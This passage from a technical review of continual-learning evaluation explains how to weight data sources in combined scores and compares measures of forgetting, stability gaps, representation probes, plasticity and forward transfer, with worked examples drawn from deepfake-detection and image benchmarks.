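Other scores are a ratio of two such averages, E[V₁]/E[V₂]. Precision, for example, is the share of correct answers among the images that the detector labels fake, so V₁ is 1 for a correctly labelled fake and V₂ is 1 for every image labelled fake. The score of the combined table is still a weighted mean of the scores on the separate sources, but the weight of source d is proportional to λₔ · Eₔ[V₂], where Eₔ is the average over that source. This is because Eₔ[V₁] equals Eₔ[V₂] times the score on each source, so the combined numerator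 is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by λₔ · Eₔ[V₂].

In an invented example, two sources, X and Y, have 1,000 test images each and equal weights. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| | Source X | Source Y | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Images labelled fake | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Fakes labelled fake | 300 | 90 | 390 |
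| Precision | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% | 65% |
| F1 | 75% | 45% | 65% |

The mean of the two F1 scores is 60%. Averaging precision and recall first gives 65% and 75%, and the F1 calculated from those averages is 69.6%. The F1 on the combined images is 65%. When the images are combined, X has five times the weight of Y in recall, because it has five times as many fakes, but only twice the weight in F1.

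The weights for precision and F1 also depend on the model. If another detector labelled only 100 of Y's images fake, and still 300 of X's, Y's weight in the combined precision would fall from a half to a quarter. Two methods' combined scores could then differ partly because the sources have different weights, even when the evaluator chose the same λₔ for both.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on real and on fake images, and each of these accuracies weights the sources differently. In the example, balanced accuracy is 80% on X and 83.3% on Y, but 75% on the combined images, lower than on either source. Like AUC, it is therefore not a weighted mean of the scores on the separate sources. DCASE ranks sound classifiers by this kind of score, so an average of its per-source results summarizes performance on the separate sources but does not predict balanced accuracy on a mixed stream.

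To get F1 or precision on all the data, an evaluator can add up the sources' confusion matrices with stated weights and calculate the score once from the total. The mean of the per-source scores still summarizes how well the model does on a typical source, but it shouldn't be labelled as the score on all the data.

Piérard and colleagues also define a bottleneck source, the one whose removal would raise the combined score the most. It is not always the source with the lowest score. Suppose B had 8,000 test items in the running example, and A and C had 1,000 each. The pooled accuracy of method S would be 75.2%. S has its lowest accuracy on C, but leaving out C would raise the pooled accuracy only to 75.6%, while leaving out B would raise it to 80%. A developer who wants to improve pooled accuracy should therefore work on B first, even though C is harder.

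### Choosing the weights

The best weights are the shares of data that each source will supply once the model is in use. If a factory expects 70% of its images from camera A, 20% from B and 10% from C, the evaluator should use 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whatever the sizes of the test sets. Test-set sizes often reflect how easy it was to collect images, so they make poor weights unless someone drew the test items at random from the real stream. The evaluator may also want to give more weight to sources where mistakes do more harm.

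Without such information, equal weights are a reasonable default, but they depend on what counts as a source. Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026), in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, tested detectors on 22 datasets. Several of these share the same real videos, so they grouped the datasets into 12 families and gave each family equal weight. Six of the datasets are parts of FaceForensics++, which they used to train the detectors. These six make up 8% of the average as one family, but would have made up 27% if each dataset had equal weight.

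The weights also affected how large the difference between two methods looked. Collins and colleagues compared a classifier trained on the combined features of four detectors with a weighted average of the four detectors' scores. The classifier's AUC was 0.3 points higher when each family counted equally and 1.2 points higher when each video counted equally. The 0.3-point lead was not statistically significant in any of their three training runs.

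Leaving out a source gives it a weight of zero, which can matter more than the choice among other weights. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of training a language model, using 12 benchmarks in mathematics, logic and science. They ranked the nine methods with equal weights per subject, equal weights per benchmark, and weights based on the number of test items. The second and third rankings each had a correlation of 0.88 with the first. A ranking from only six benchmarks, none of them in logic, had a correlation of −0.33 with the first. The researchers trained each version only three times and the differences were small, so chance affects all the rankings. But every ranking used the same runs, so the reversal came from the choice of benchmarks.

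When nobody knows the future mix, the evaluator can work out which mixes would favour each method. In the running example, P's accuracy minus S's is −22 points on A, +4 on B and +18 on C. With weights a, b and c, P is ahead when 4b + 18c is greater than 22a. P is therefore better whenever A supplies less than about 15% of the data, and S is better whenever A supplies more than 45%. Between those limits, the better method depends on how the rest is split between B and C. If A supplies 30%, for example, P is better when C supplies more than about 27% of all the data, and S is better when C supplies less.

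## Measuring what was forgotten

Most papers report a measure of forgetting alongside the average accuracy. Nearly all such measures compare the final accuracy on a source with an earlier accuracy on the same source, both taken from one column of the accuracy matrix. Researchers disagree about which earlier accuracy to use, so two papers can report different amounts of forgetting for the same matrix.

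Lopez-Paz and Ranzato start from the accuracy right after training on the source. Their measure, backward transfer, is the mean change between that point and the end of training:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ [R(T,j) − R(j,j)], for j = 1 to T−1.

The sum leaves out the last source because no training follows it. In the running example, method P lost 24 points on A and 10 on B, so its backward transfer is −17. Method S lost 2 points on A and none on B, which gives −1. A positive value means later training improved accuracy on earlier sources. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits, their method reached +5 points after one pass through the data.

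Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, start from the best accuracy the model ever had on the source before the final stage. Their forgetting measure is

F = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ [maxᵢ R(i,j) − R(T,j)], for j = 1 to T−1 and i = 1 to T−1.

The forgetting measure is 17 for P and 1 for S, the same as backward transfer with the sign reversed, because neither method ever did better on A or B than right after training on it. The two measures differ when accuracy on a source first rises and then falls. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a source with accuracies of 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% after four stages. Backward transfer compares the final 50% with the initial 70%, while the forgetting measure compares it with the peak of 80%.

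Geng and colleagues use a third formula. For each source, they subtract the accuracy right after training on it from the accuracy after each later stage. They average these changes over the stages, then over the sources. They reverse the sign in their tables, so a positive number means forgetting. The three formulas give very different results on Chaudhry and colleagues' example.

| Measure | Calculation for the example source | Result in points |
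|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer | 50 − 70 | −20 |
| Forgetting measure | 80 − 50 | 30 |
| Forgetting degree of Geng and colleagues | 70 − mean of 80, 60 and 50 | 6.7 |

For method P, the forgetting degree is 13.5 and the forgetting measure is 17. The forgetting degree is lower because the model still did well on source A for part of the later training, scoring 80 after the second stage.

The forgetting measure tends to overstate forgetting on long sequences, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a source never changes, but each test result varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. Backward transfer is then zero on average, but the best of five earlier tests is on average 1.2 points above the true accuracy, and the best of 29 is about two points above it. On ImageNet-Mix, which has 30 sources, the forgetting measure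 could therefore show a loss of two points on the first source when the model had forgotten nothing.

### Names and signs

Papers use the name "average forgetting" for different formulas. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) cites Chaudhry and colleagues for the term but measures the drop from the accuracy right after training on a source, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed. Chaudhry and colleagues measure the drop from the maximum earlier accuracy, and mention the accuracy right after training as an alternative starting point. Their maximum includes stages before the model trained on the source, which matters when all sources share the same labels, since a model can then do well on a source before training on it.

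Mistakes about a measure's sign are more serious. Li and colleagues measure the change in accuracy on each class separately, because classes with few examples often improve as later sources arrive. They define this "class performance drift" as the final accuracy minus the accuracy right after training, but state that a positive value indicates degradation. By their formula, a class that fell from 80% to 60% would have a drift of −20 points, which would be an improvement according to their text. In their chart, lower is better and the methods they describe as forgetting more have higher drift, so the chart probably plots the formula with its sign reversed.

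Readers can tell whether a positive score means forgetting by looking at a method that almost certainly forgot a lot. EWC is such a method in the results of Geng and colleagues, and its forgetting degree on ImageNet-C is 26.69, so positive numbers there mean forgetting.

### Little learned, little to forget

The main weakness of all these measures is that a method can score well by learning little, as the ImageNet-C results of Geng and colleagues show.

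| Method | Final per-source average (%) | Forgetting degree (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CPrompt | 49.71 | −0.82 |
| S-Prompts | 45.26 | 0.47 |
| DualPrompt | 77.25 | 2.51 |
| EWC | 45.07 | 26.69 |

CPrompt gained slightly on earlier sources and ranks first of the 13 methods on forgetting, but tenth on accuracy. DualPrompt ranks eighth on forgetting and second on accuracy. Choosing CPrompt over DualPrompt because it forgets less would mean losing more than 27 points of accuracy to avoid a 2.5-point loss on earlier sources.

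S-Prompts and EWC ended with almost the same accuracy, but EWC learned the sources fairly well and then forgot much of what it had learned, while S-Prompts forgot almost nothing but never learned the sources well. A developer would have to reduce forgetting in EWC and improve the initial learning in S-Prompts.

Li and colleagues found something similar on DomainNet. The frozen model, SimpleCIL, had the lowest overall drift, but its final accuracy of 40.6% was the lowest of the nine methods they compared.

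A method designed to prevent forgetting can appear to forget more than naive fine-tuning, as EWC did on Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits. After one pass through the data, EWC had a backward transfer of −19 points, compared with −8 for naive fine-tuning, although its final average accuracy was higher, at 55% against 53%. Separate small networks for each source had a backward transfer of zero, because later training never changed them, but their final average accuracy was only 56%.

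Longer training also changes how much a model can lose. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato raised the number of training passes from one to five, naive fine-tuning's backward transfer went from −8 to −40 points, while its final average accuracy fell only from 53% to 43%. Accuracy right after each stage must therefore have risen from about 61% to 81%. Most of the extra measured forgetting was of things the model had not learned with one pass.

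### Dividing by what was learned

One proposed repair is to measure the share of accuracy that a model loses. Wang, Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning*, illustrate the reason with two invented learners, one of which always has exactly half the accuracy of the other. The forgetting measure is 12.5 points for the better learner and 6.25 for the worse one, although both lost the same share of what they knew. Their relative forgetting for source j is

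fⱼ = maxᵢ (1 − R(T,j)/R(i,j)), for i = 1 to T,

and comes to 42% for both learners when averaged over the sources.

In the running example, method P's relative loss is 26.7% on A and 11.4% on B, with a mean of 19.0%. For S, the losses are 2.2% and 0%, with a mean of 1.1%. Wang, Michel and colleagues instead divide by all T sources and count the last as zero, which gives 12.7% for P and 0.7% for S. Dividing by T makes the measure depend on the length of the sequence, because the zero for the last source lowers the mean more when there are few sources. But it also lets them estimate the final average by multiplying the mean accuracy right after training by one minus the relative forgetting. For P, this gives 89.3 × (1 − 0.127), or about 78.0, which matches the true average.

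Relative forgetting can never be negative, because the maximum in its formula includes the final stage. A source on which the model improved counts as zero, so its gain cannot cancel a loss on another source, as it can in backward transfer.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) use a relative measure for a similar reason in *The Importance of Being Lazy*. They compare networks of different widths, which also differ in how well they learn each task, and argue that measuring absolute forgetting has led to misleading conclusions about whether larger networks forget less.

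Relative forgetting makes losses from different starting points easier to compare, but it doesn't account for sources that a method never learned well. Method S, for example, never learned B well, but its relative forgetting on B is zero because it lost nothing on B afterwards. P's forgetting is about 17 times S's on both the absolute and the relative measure.

Relative forgetting also doesn't account for accuracy that comes from guessing. A deepfake detector whose accuracy on a balanced test set falls from 90% to 50% does no better than guessing, but its relative forgetting is only 44%. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the loss in accuracy by the difference between the earlier accuracy and chance, which gives 100% for the detector. With chance at 10% in the running example, this adjusted loss is 21.4% for P and 1.3% for S.

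Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *We Need a More Robust Classifier*, try to build the model's final accuracy into the measure. They study models that classify time series, such as recordings of human movement, and multiply each source's relative loss by its final error rate:

PRF = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ maxᵢ (1 − R(T,j)) · (R(i,j) − R(T,j))/R(i,j), for i and j = 1 to T−1,

with accuracies written as fractions. They call this performance-aware relative forgetting. In their example, a strong model falls from 80% to 40% on one source and from 90% to 45% on another, while a weak model falls from 40% to 22% and from 30% to 17%. The strong model loses more in points (42.5 against 15.5) and in relative terms (50% against 44%). The new measure reverses the order, with 28.8% for the strong model and 35.5% for the weak one. Liu and colleagues print slightly different values for the weak model, which don't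 change the order.

The measure does not help in the running example, where it gives 5.8% for P and 0.1% for S.

| Measure | Method P | Method S |
|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer (points) | −17.0 | −1.0 |
| Forgetting measure (points) | 17.0 | 1.0 |
| Forgetting degree of Geng and colleagues (points) | 13.5 | 0.75 |
| Relative forgetting, over A and B | 19.0% | 1.1% |
| Loss relative to accuracy above chance | 21.4% | 1.3% |
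| Performance-aware relative forgetting | 5.8% | 0.1% |

P's score is now more than 40 times as large as S's, although both methods end with the same average. S's high error rate on B adds nothing to its score because it is multiplied by a loss of zero. S did worst on C, which the measure leaves out because C was the last source in training.

When models improve on an old source, the extra factor can give the less accurate model a better score. Lower scores are supposed to be better, but a rise from 40% to 50% gives −12.5%, while a rise from 72% to 90%, the same relative gain, gives only −2.5%. The result is also hard to interpret, because 5.8% is not a share of anything the model knew. Reporting relative forgetting and final accuracy separately is clearer.

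### Why a random classifier can appear to forget

Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, raise a different objection, which applies when new classes arrive at each stage. Their example is a classifier that guesses at random through five stages, each of which adds two classes. Its accuracy is 50% after the first stage, when it chooses between two classes, 25% after the second, when it chooses among four, and 10% after the last, when it chooses among ten. Its average forgetting is 16.04 percentage points, although it never learned anything.

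Accuracy falls because the task gets harder as classes are added. A model may still distinguish two classes it learned together but fail because it never learned to distinguish them from classes added later. Michel and colleagues call this setup-induced forgetting. To correct for it, they divide a model's average accuracy and average forgetting by those of a random classifier, then rescale the results so that the values at the end of training stay the same.

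This objection doesn't apply to domain-incremental learning, where every source has the same labels. The expected accuracy of guessing therefore never changes, and its expected forgetting is zero, so the correction to accuracy has no effect and the correction to forgetting would mean dividing by zero. The test items and possible answers for an old source also stay the same, so any real fall in accuracy on it comes from a change in the model.

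If joint training reaches 95% on one source and 60% on another, a model has much more accuracy to lose on the easier one. Average forgetting also depends on which source comes last, because the average leaves that source out. A benchmark that puts its easiest source last will tend to show less forgetting than one that puts it first, even with the same method.

Uneven classes make the differences larger. For example, the naively fine-tuned deepfake detector scored 13.98% on the mostly fake Celeb-DF test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A loss measured this way can therefore exceed 100% of the accuracy above chance. Balanced accuracy avoids most of this problem.

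### Losses between two tests

All the measures so far use only tests run at the end of each training stage, so they miss temporary drops in performance on earlier data when training switches to new data. De Lange and colleagues tested models after every training step and named this drop and the partial recovery that follows it the stability gap. They found it even with methods designed to prevent forgetting, including replay, distillation and penalties on weight changes.

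They also found the gap in domain-incremental learning, when they trained a network with replay on four picture styles from a reduced version of DomainNet. In another experiment, they trained on digits in three stages, rotating the images by a further 10 to 80 degrees at each stage. The gap grew as the rotation between stages increased.

Replay does not prevent the collapse because the gradient of the old loss is close to zero at the end of a stage, so the large gradient of the new data determines the first steps almost alone. The replayed examples start to pull the weights back only once the loss on them has risen. Storing more old data therefore doesn't remove the gap. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* notes that the gap remains even when the model trains on all the old data together with the new.

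De Lange and colleagues propose two measures for it. Average minimum accuracy takes, for each earlier source, the lowest accuracy at any test after the end of its own stage, and averages these minima:

min-ACC = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ minₙ Aₙ(j), for j = 1 to T−1,

where Aₙ(j) is the accuracy on source j at test n. Worst-case accuracy combines this with the accuracy on the newest source:

WC-ACC = (1/T) · R(T,T) + (1 − 1/T) · min-ACC.

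It can never be higher than the final per-source average, provided that the tests include one at the end of training.

With tests only at the end of each stage, worst-case accuracy is 78.0 for both P and S, the same as their final averages, because neither method scored lower on A or B in an earlier test than in the last one. Suppose more frequent tests showed S falling to 50 on A and 44 on B soon after the switch to C, then recovering, while P declined steadily. P's worst-case accuracy would stay at 78.0 and S's would drop to 55.3, but S's backward transfer would still be −1.

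Measured forgetting depends heavily on how often the evaluator tests the model. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on 100 classes of images that arrived in 20 groups. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but its minimum accuracies during training were much lower.

| Training steps between tests | Average minimum accuracy (%) | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
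| 10 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

When its accuracy on each earlier group was lowest, the model classified almost none of that group's images correctly. Papers that report these measures should therefore state the testing interval, and comparisons between methods should use the same interval.

De Lange and colleagues also define windowed forgetting, the largest drop in accuracy within any w consecutive tests, averaged over the sources. It can be computed without knowing when one source ends and the next begins, so it also suits streams that change gradually. In the same experiment, the largest drop within ten training steps was 56.6 points on average.

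Later work often measures the gap directly. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) defines it as the accuracy on old tasks just before a switch minus the lowest accuracy on those tasks during the next 1,000 batches, averaged over all switches. The gap was 1.5 points for the paper's full method, about 16 points without one of its components, and 38 points for a system that restored old abilities only in a separate offline phase. That system was 87.6% accurate on incoming batches before training on them, compared with 97.7% for the full method.

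The gap matters most when people use a model while it is still learning, because they also get its answers during a collapse. If a factory keeps its old model running until the new one has finished training, a temporary collapse harms nobody. De Lange and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the incoming data could cause such collapses on purpose.

### Lost answers and lost features

A model's accuracy on an old source can fall even when the model retains most of what it learned about that source. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. If training only changed the order of the features that a network passes to its final layer, that layer's weights would no longer match the features and accuracy would collapse. But the features would still contain the same information, so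 a new final layer could restore the accuracy.

They therefore measure forgetting in the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on top of the frozen network. To measure what the network has lost about source A, an evaluator

1. takes the saved model from the end of A's stage, freezes it and trains a new linear classifier on its features, using A's training data;
2. does the same with the model from the end of the whole sequence;
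3. tests both classifiers on A's test set and subtracts the later accuracy from the earlier one.

Suppose the probe on method P's model scores 91 on A after the first stage and 87 after the third. P's own accuracy on A fell by 24 points, but the probe's fell by only 4, so the features kept most of their usable information. Most of the damage is in the final layer, and retraining that layer on a few old examples might repair much of it. If the probe's accuracy had fallen by 20 points, the network would need to learn the features again.

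Davari and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and then on indoor scenes, bird species and flowers. With naive fine-tuning, the network's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply, but its probe accuracy fell much less and came close to that of networks trained with LwF and EWC. Ordinary accuracy therefore exaggerated how much LwF and EWC protected the features. The tasks in these experiments had different labels and usually separate final layers. In domain-incremental learning, all sources share one final layer, which later training keeps changing, so the size of the effect may differ.

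Like the other measures, probes can favor a network that barely changes, because it keeps its old features. EWC with a strong penalty kept the highest probe accuracy on earlier tasks, but reached only 42.1% on the scenes and 38.3% on the birds, compared with 56.9% and 54.5% for naive fine-tuning.

A good probe result also doesn't prove that the network remembers what it learned from the old source. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) repeats this warning from van de Ven and colleagues, and adds tests on saved models and an experiment that resets the final layer to see how much accuracy the network can regain. The problem is worse with pre-trained networks, because their features may already separate the classes well without any training on the source. An evaluator should therefore also train a probe on the starting network. If that probe scores 85 on A in the example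 above, P's drop from 91 to 87 cancels two thirds of the 6 points that training had added to probe accuracy.

Some researchers instead use a similarity score, such as centred kernel alignment, to compare the features before and after training. Davari and colleagues object that such a score shows how much the features changed but not whether they got better or worse. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that the field has no settled definition of forgetting in the features, so papers need to state exactly which test they used.

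For deepfake detectors, the AUC on each source is an easier check that needs no old training data. If a detector has only become more likely to label images real, its accuracy on Celeb-DF will fall sharply but its AUC there will stay the same. If it can no longer tell real faces from fakes, the AUC will fall too.

Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, test a network's features on new tasks instead of old ones. For each of several unseen tasks, they train the network further on a small sample and measure its accuracy on that task. This accuracy kept improving as the network learned more tasks, though more slowly than when it trained on all the tasks together. Replay and penalties on weight changes greatly improved accuracy on old tasks but did little to make the features more useful for new ones.

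One experiment used artificial tasks that alternated between two sets of underlying features to observe features disappearing. The network's weights moved towards the correct features during tasks that used them and away during tasks that didn't. Their similarity to the correct features levelled off at about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, because each task without those features undid part of the progress.

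## Measuring how well new sources are learned

A method that learns little has little to forget, so an evaluator also needs to measure how well the model learned each source in the first place. The simplest measure is learning accuracy, the mean accuracy on each source right after training on it:

LA = (1/T) Σⱼ R(j,j), for j = 1 to T.

Learning accuracy is the average of the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, and Graldi and colleagues use it as their measure of plasticity. In the running example, it is (90 + 88 + 90)/3 = 89.3 for method P and (90 + 74 + 72)/3 = 78.7 for method S. Unlike the forgetting measures, it includes the last source, so S's weak result on C lowers its average.

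### Intransigence

Learning accuracy alone doesn't show whether 78.7 is a poor result or a good one on hard sources. Intransigence measures how far the diagonal falls short of a reference model. If R*(j) is the reference model's accuracy on source j, then

I = (1/T) Σⱼ [R*(j) − R(j,j)].

The joint reference scores 91, 89 and 91 on the three sources. Method P falls one point short on every source, so its intransigence is 1.0. Method S falls short by 1, 15 and 19 points, so its intransigence is 11.7.

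Other references give very different numbers. Suppose three separate models, each trained on only one source, score 90, 86 and 84. Suppose also that both methods started from the same pre-trained network, which scores 70, 68 and 66 when frozen with a simple classifier on top.

| Reference | Reference accuracy on A, B, C | Intransigence of P | Intransigence of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 91, 89, 91 | 1.0 | 11.7 |
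| Separate model per source | 90, 86, 84 | −2.7 | 8.0 |
| Frozen starting model | 70, 68, 66 | −21.3 | −10.7 |

The gap between P and S is 10.7 points in every row because intransigence is the reference's mean accuracy minus learning accuracy. Changing a reference that all methods share therefore never changes their ranking, but it does change what intransigence measures. Against the joint model, intransigence shows how much accuracy a method left unlearned, though the joint model has an advantage on early sources because it also trained on later ones. Against the separate models, P's negative value means that earlier training helped it learn B and C. Comparison with the frozen model shows how much accuracy the training added, which was 21.3 points for P and 10.7 for S.

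Methods can rank differently on intransigence and learning accuracy when each method has its own reference, as happens when papers use different pre-trained networks. A method that starts from a weaker network can then have both lower intransigence and lower learning accuracy than another method.

### High learning accuracy without much learning

A model can have high accuracies on the diagonal because the sources are easy. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *New Insights for the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning*, trained models with several methods on sequences of image classes, showing each image only once. GEM, the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, had a learning accuracy of 91.1% on photographs of house numbers and 63.0% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection of small pictures of 100 kinds of object.

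Pre-training can have just as large an effect. On CIFAR-100, a simple replay method called ER-Ring had a learning accuracy of 63.2%, and a more elaborate one, DualNet, had 74.7%. When Jung and colleagues gave both methods features from a pre-trained network instead of raw images, ER-Ring rose to 77.4% and DualNet to 76.7%, so the gap of more than 11 points disappeared. A reader who compared ER-Ring with pre-trained features in one paper to DualNet without them in another would wrongly conclude that ER-Ring was the more plastic method.

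Learning accuracy also depends on the amount of training. Jung and colleagues found it was 10 to 20 points lower with a single pass through the data than with repeated passes, on all three benchmarks where they compared the two.

A model may also do well on a new source before training on it, because the source closely resembles an earlier one. The accuracy matrix shows this if it includes the entries just above the diagonal, which give the accuracy on each source just before the model trains on it. In the running example, P gained 28 points on both B and C, going from 60 to 88 on B and from 62 to 90 on C. S gained 14 points on B and 15 on C. If a model instead goes from 85 to 88, nearly all of its diagonal score comes from what it knew before that stage.

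### Speed of learning

Researchers use the word "plasticity" for accuracy after full training on a new source, for the speed of learning it, and for the ability to keep learning over a long sequence of sources. Two models can match on one of these and differ on another. For example, both may reach 90% accuracy on images from a new camera, one after 50 labelled images and the other after 5,000. Their learning accuracy is the same, but the factory has to label 100 times as many images for the second model.

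Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, measure how quickly a model learns from a single example. They record the loss on the example before and after one training step and define plasticity as 1 − (loss after)/(loss before), with negative values set to zero. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5, plasticity is 0.75. The measure needs no test set, so it suits data that arrive one item at a time. However, a model that only memorises each item would also score well.

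Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, measured learning speed on a larger scale. They saved a copy of the model after every stage, then trained each copy for ten steps on k examples from each task, past or future, and tested it on that task. They used k values of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, so 20 tasks require 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 tests. They describe k both as the number of examples per task and as the number per class, which makes a tenfold difference on a ten-class task.

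They compared naive fine-tuning, EWC, two replay methods (ER and DER++), A-GEM (a more efficient version of GEM), and MER (which adds a form of meta-learning to replay). Only one of their five image sequences, ROT-MNIST-20, keeps the same labels throughout. It shows the ten digits in 20 stages, with the images rotated a further 20 degrees at each stage.

To measure speed separately from accuracy, Inamdar and colleagues define per-shot plasticity, or SAUCE. An evaluator

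1. records the model's error after each number of examples;
2. rescales the errors so that the worst becomes 1 and the best becomes 0;
3. calculates the area under the resulting curve and divides it by the largest number of examples.

A lower SAUCE is better. Suppose one model's error is 40% with no examples and 20%, 15%, 12% and 10% after 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples, while another's is 40%, 35%, 30%, 20% and 10% at the same points. Both models start at 40% and finish at 10%, but the first has a SAUCE of 0.14 and the second 0.40. These figures follow the verbal definition because the printed formula subtracts the lowest error only once, instead of once per example, and can give values above 1.

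The few-shot tests changed the usual verdict on several methods.

| Method | Verdict from the usual measures | Result of the few-shot tests |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | Forgets earlier tasks, often down to chance | Recovers close to its earlier accuracy with five examples, and adapts fastest overall |
| EWC | Learns new tasks about as well as the others | Does worse on future tasks as long sequences go on, even with ten examples |
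| A-GEM | Learns new tasks about as well as the others | Adapts well when tasks are unrelated, poorly when they overlap |
| ER and DER++ | Remember earlier tasks best | Reach high accuracy, but improve more slowly per example than naive fine-tuning |

After naive fine-tuning, the model recovered much more on old tasks than on tasks it had never trained on. It had therefore kept knowledge that its ordinary test scores did not reveal. Learning accuracy was nearly identical for all the methods, so it could not have distinguished EWC from the rest.

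SAUCE has a weakness similar to that of relative forgetting. It rescales each model's errors to that model's own range, so it ignores how much the model learned. A model whose error falls from 50% to 45% after one example and never improves again has a SAUCE of 0.05, which is better than that of either model above. This may be why EWC had one of the best SAUCE scores on future tasks in a 20-stage CIFAR-100 sequence while its accuracy on those tasks was falling. Few-shot accuracy and SAUCE should be reported together.

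The evidence is weaker for domain-incremental learning. On ROT-MNIST-20, SAUCE was about the same for all methods and stayed flat over the sequence, although EWC still fell behind on ten-example accuracy. Eighteen turns of 20 degrees make a full circle, so the last two stages nearly repeat the first two, and most methods improved near the end as a result. Inamdar and colleagues also used different learning rates for the adaptation steps on this sequence, from 0.003 for DER++, A-GEM and MER to 0.1 for ER and EWC, so some of the differences in adaptation may come from these settings.

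Few-shot recovery also requires information that domain-incremental methods usually lack. To restore accuracy on an old camera, for example, a factory would need labelled images from that camera and would have to know which new images came from it.

### Loss of plasticity over long sequences

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this loss with sequences far longer than the usual benchmarks. In one experiment, they randomly paired the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to make thousands of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained each network on the tasks in sequence, making 250 passes through 1,200 images per task and then testing on 200 others. Random pairing keeps the average difficulty constant, so falling accuracy means the network is learning less well. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by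 the 2,000th task the networks did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

In another experiment, which was domain-incremental, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognize the ten handwritten digits under 800 different scramblings of the pixels, with one pass through 60,000 images for each. They scored the network on each image before training on it, so the score reflects learning speed as well as final accuracy. The score rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. In a shorter run of 150 tasks, small networks lost the most plasticity, but even networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some.

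A third experiment used a reference model, as the intransigence measure does. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping all the old images, so forgetting was not a factor. At each step, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. The incrementally trained network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and ended with 5% lower accuracy.

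Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, almost never producing output. Penalties that keep the weights small reduced the loss of plasticity, as did resetting a few little-used units during training. Some standard techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made that loss worse.

Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity may not appear over a small number of tasks. Most domain-incremental benchmarks have between 4 and 30 sources, so high learning accuracy on them is weak evidence that a system will keep learning well over hundreds of updates. The number of stages is not the only factor, since the CIFAR-100 network fell behind after only eight stages, each with 200 passes through the data.

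Real sources differ in difficulty, so a falling diagonal may only mean that the later sources are harder. Training a network from fresh weights on each source can check for this. Elsayed and Mahmood did this on scrambled digits. The restarted network's accuracy stayed level, while the continuing network's accuracy fell below it. The level accuracy showed that the tasks were about equally hard.

Another check is to test repeatedly, as training continues, how well the model learns the same unused source. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and then discarded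 the copy. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve, which is smaller when the copy learns faster.

At first, more training on the other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The two smallest, with 5 and 12 million parameters, declined from the second cycle on, while the one with 83 million declined only after the seventh. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size. The largest had 314 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so applying these results to commercial models is an extrapolation. The changes were also small, and the largest model's best result was only a little over 1.5% better than its result after the first cycle.

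Final average accuracy can't replace these tests because it also depends on forgetting. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, compared activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with GeLU and RReLU differed by about one point in joint training (72.5% and 73.7%) but by 12 points when the classes arrived in stages (20.9% and 33.0%). These figures alone don't show how much of the 12-point gap comes from plasticity.

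### Sources the model has not yet seen

Forward transfer measures how well a model does on a source before training on it. The usual formula, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced and Shi and Wang also use, is

FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ [R(j−1,j) − bⱼ], for j = 2 to T,

where bⱼ is the accuracy of an untrained network on source j. If the untrained network scores 10, as guessing would, the forward transfer of method P is (50 + 52)/2 = 51.0 and that of S is (50 + 47)/2 = 48.5. The whole difference comes from source C, because the two models had the same score on B after the first stage.

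When classes change from stage to stage, forward transfer is close to zero by construction, because a model can't predict classes it hasn't been trained on. The measure is meaningful for domain-incremental sources, which share their labels. But if the network was pre-trained, much of the 51 points may come from the pre-training. A better baseline in that case is the frozen pre-trained network with only its final layer trained on the same earlier sources.

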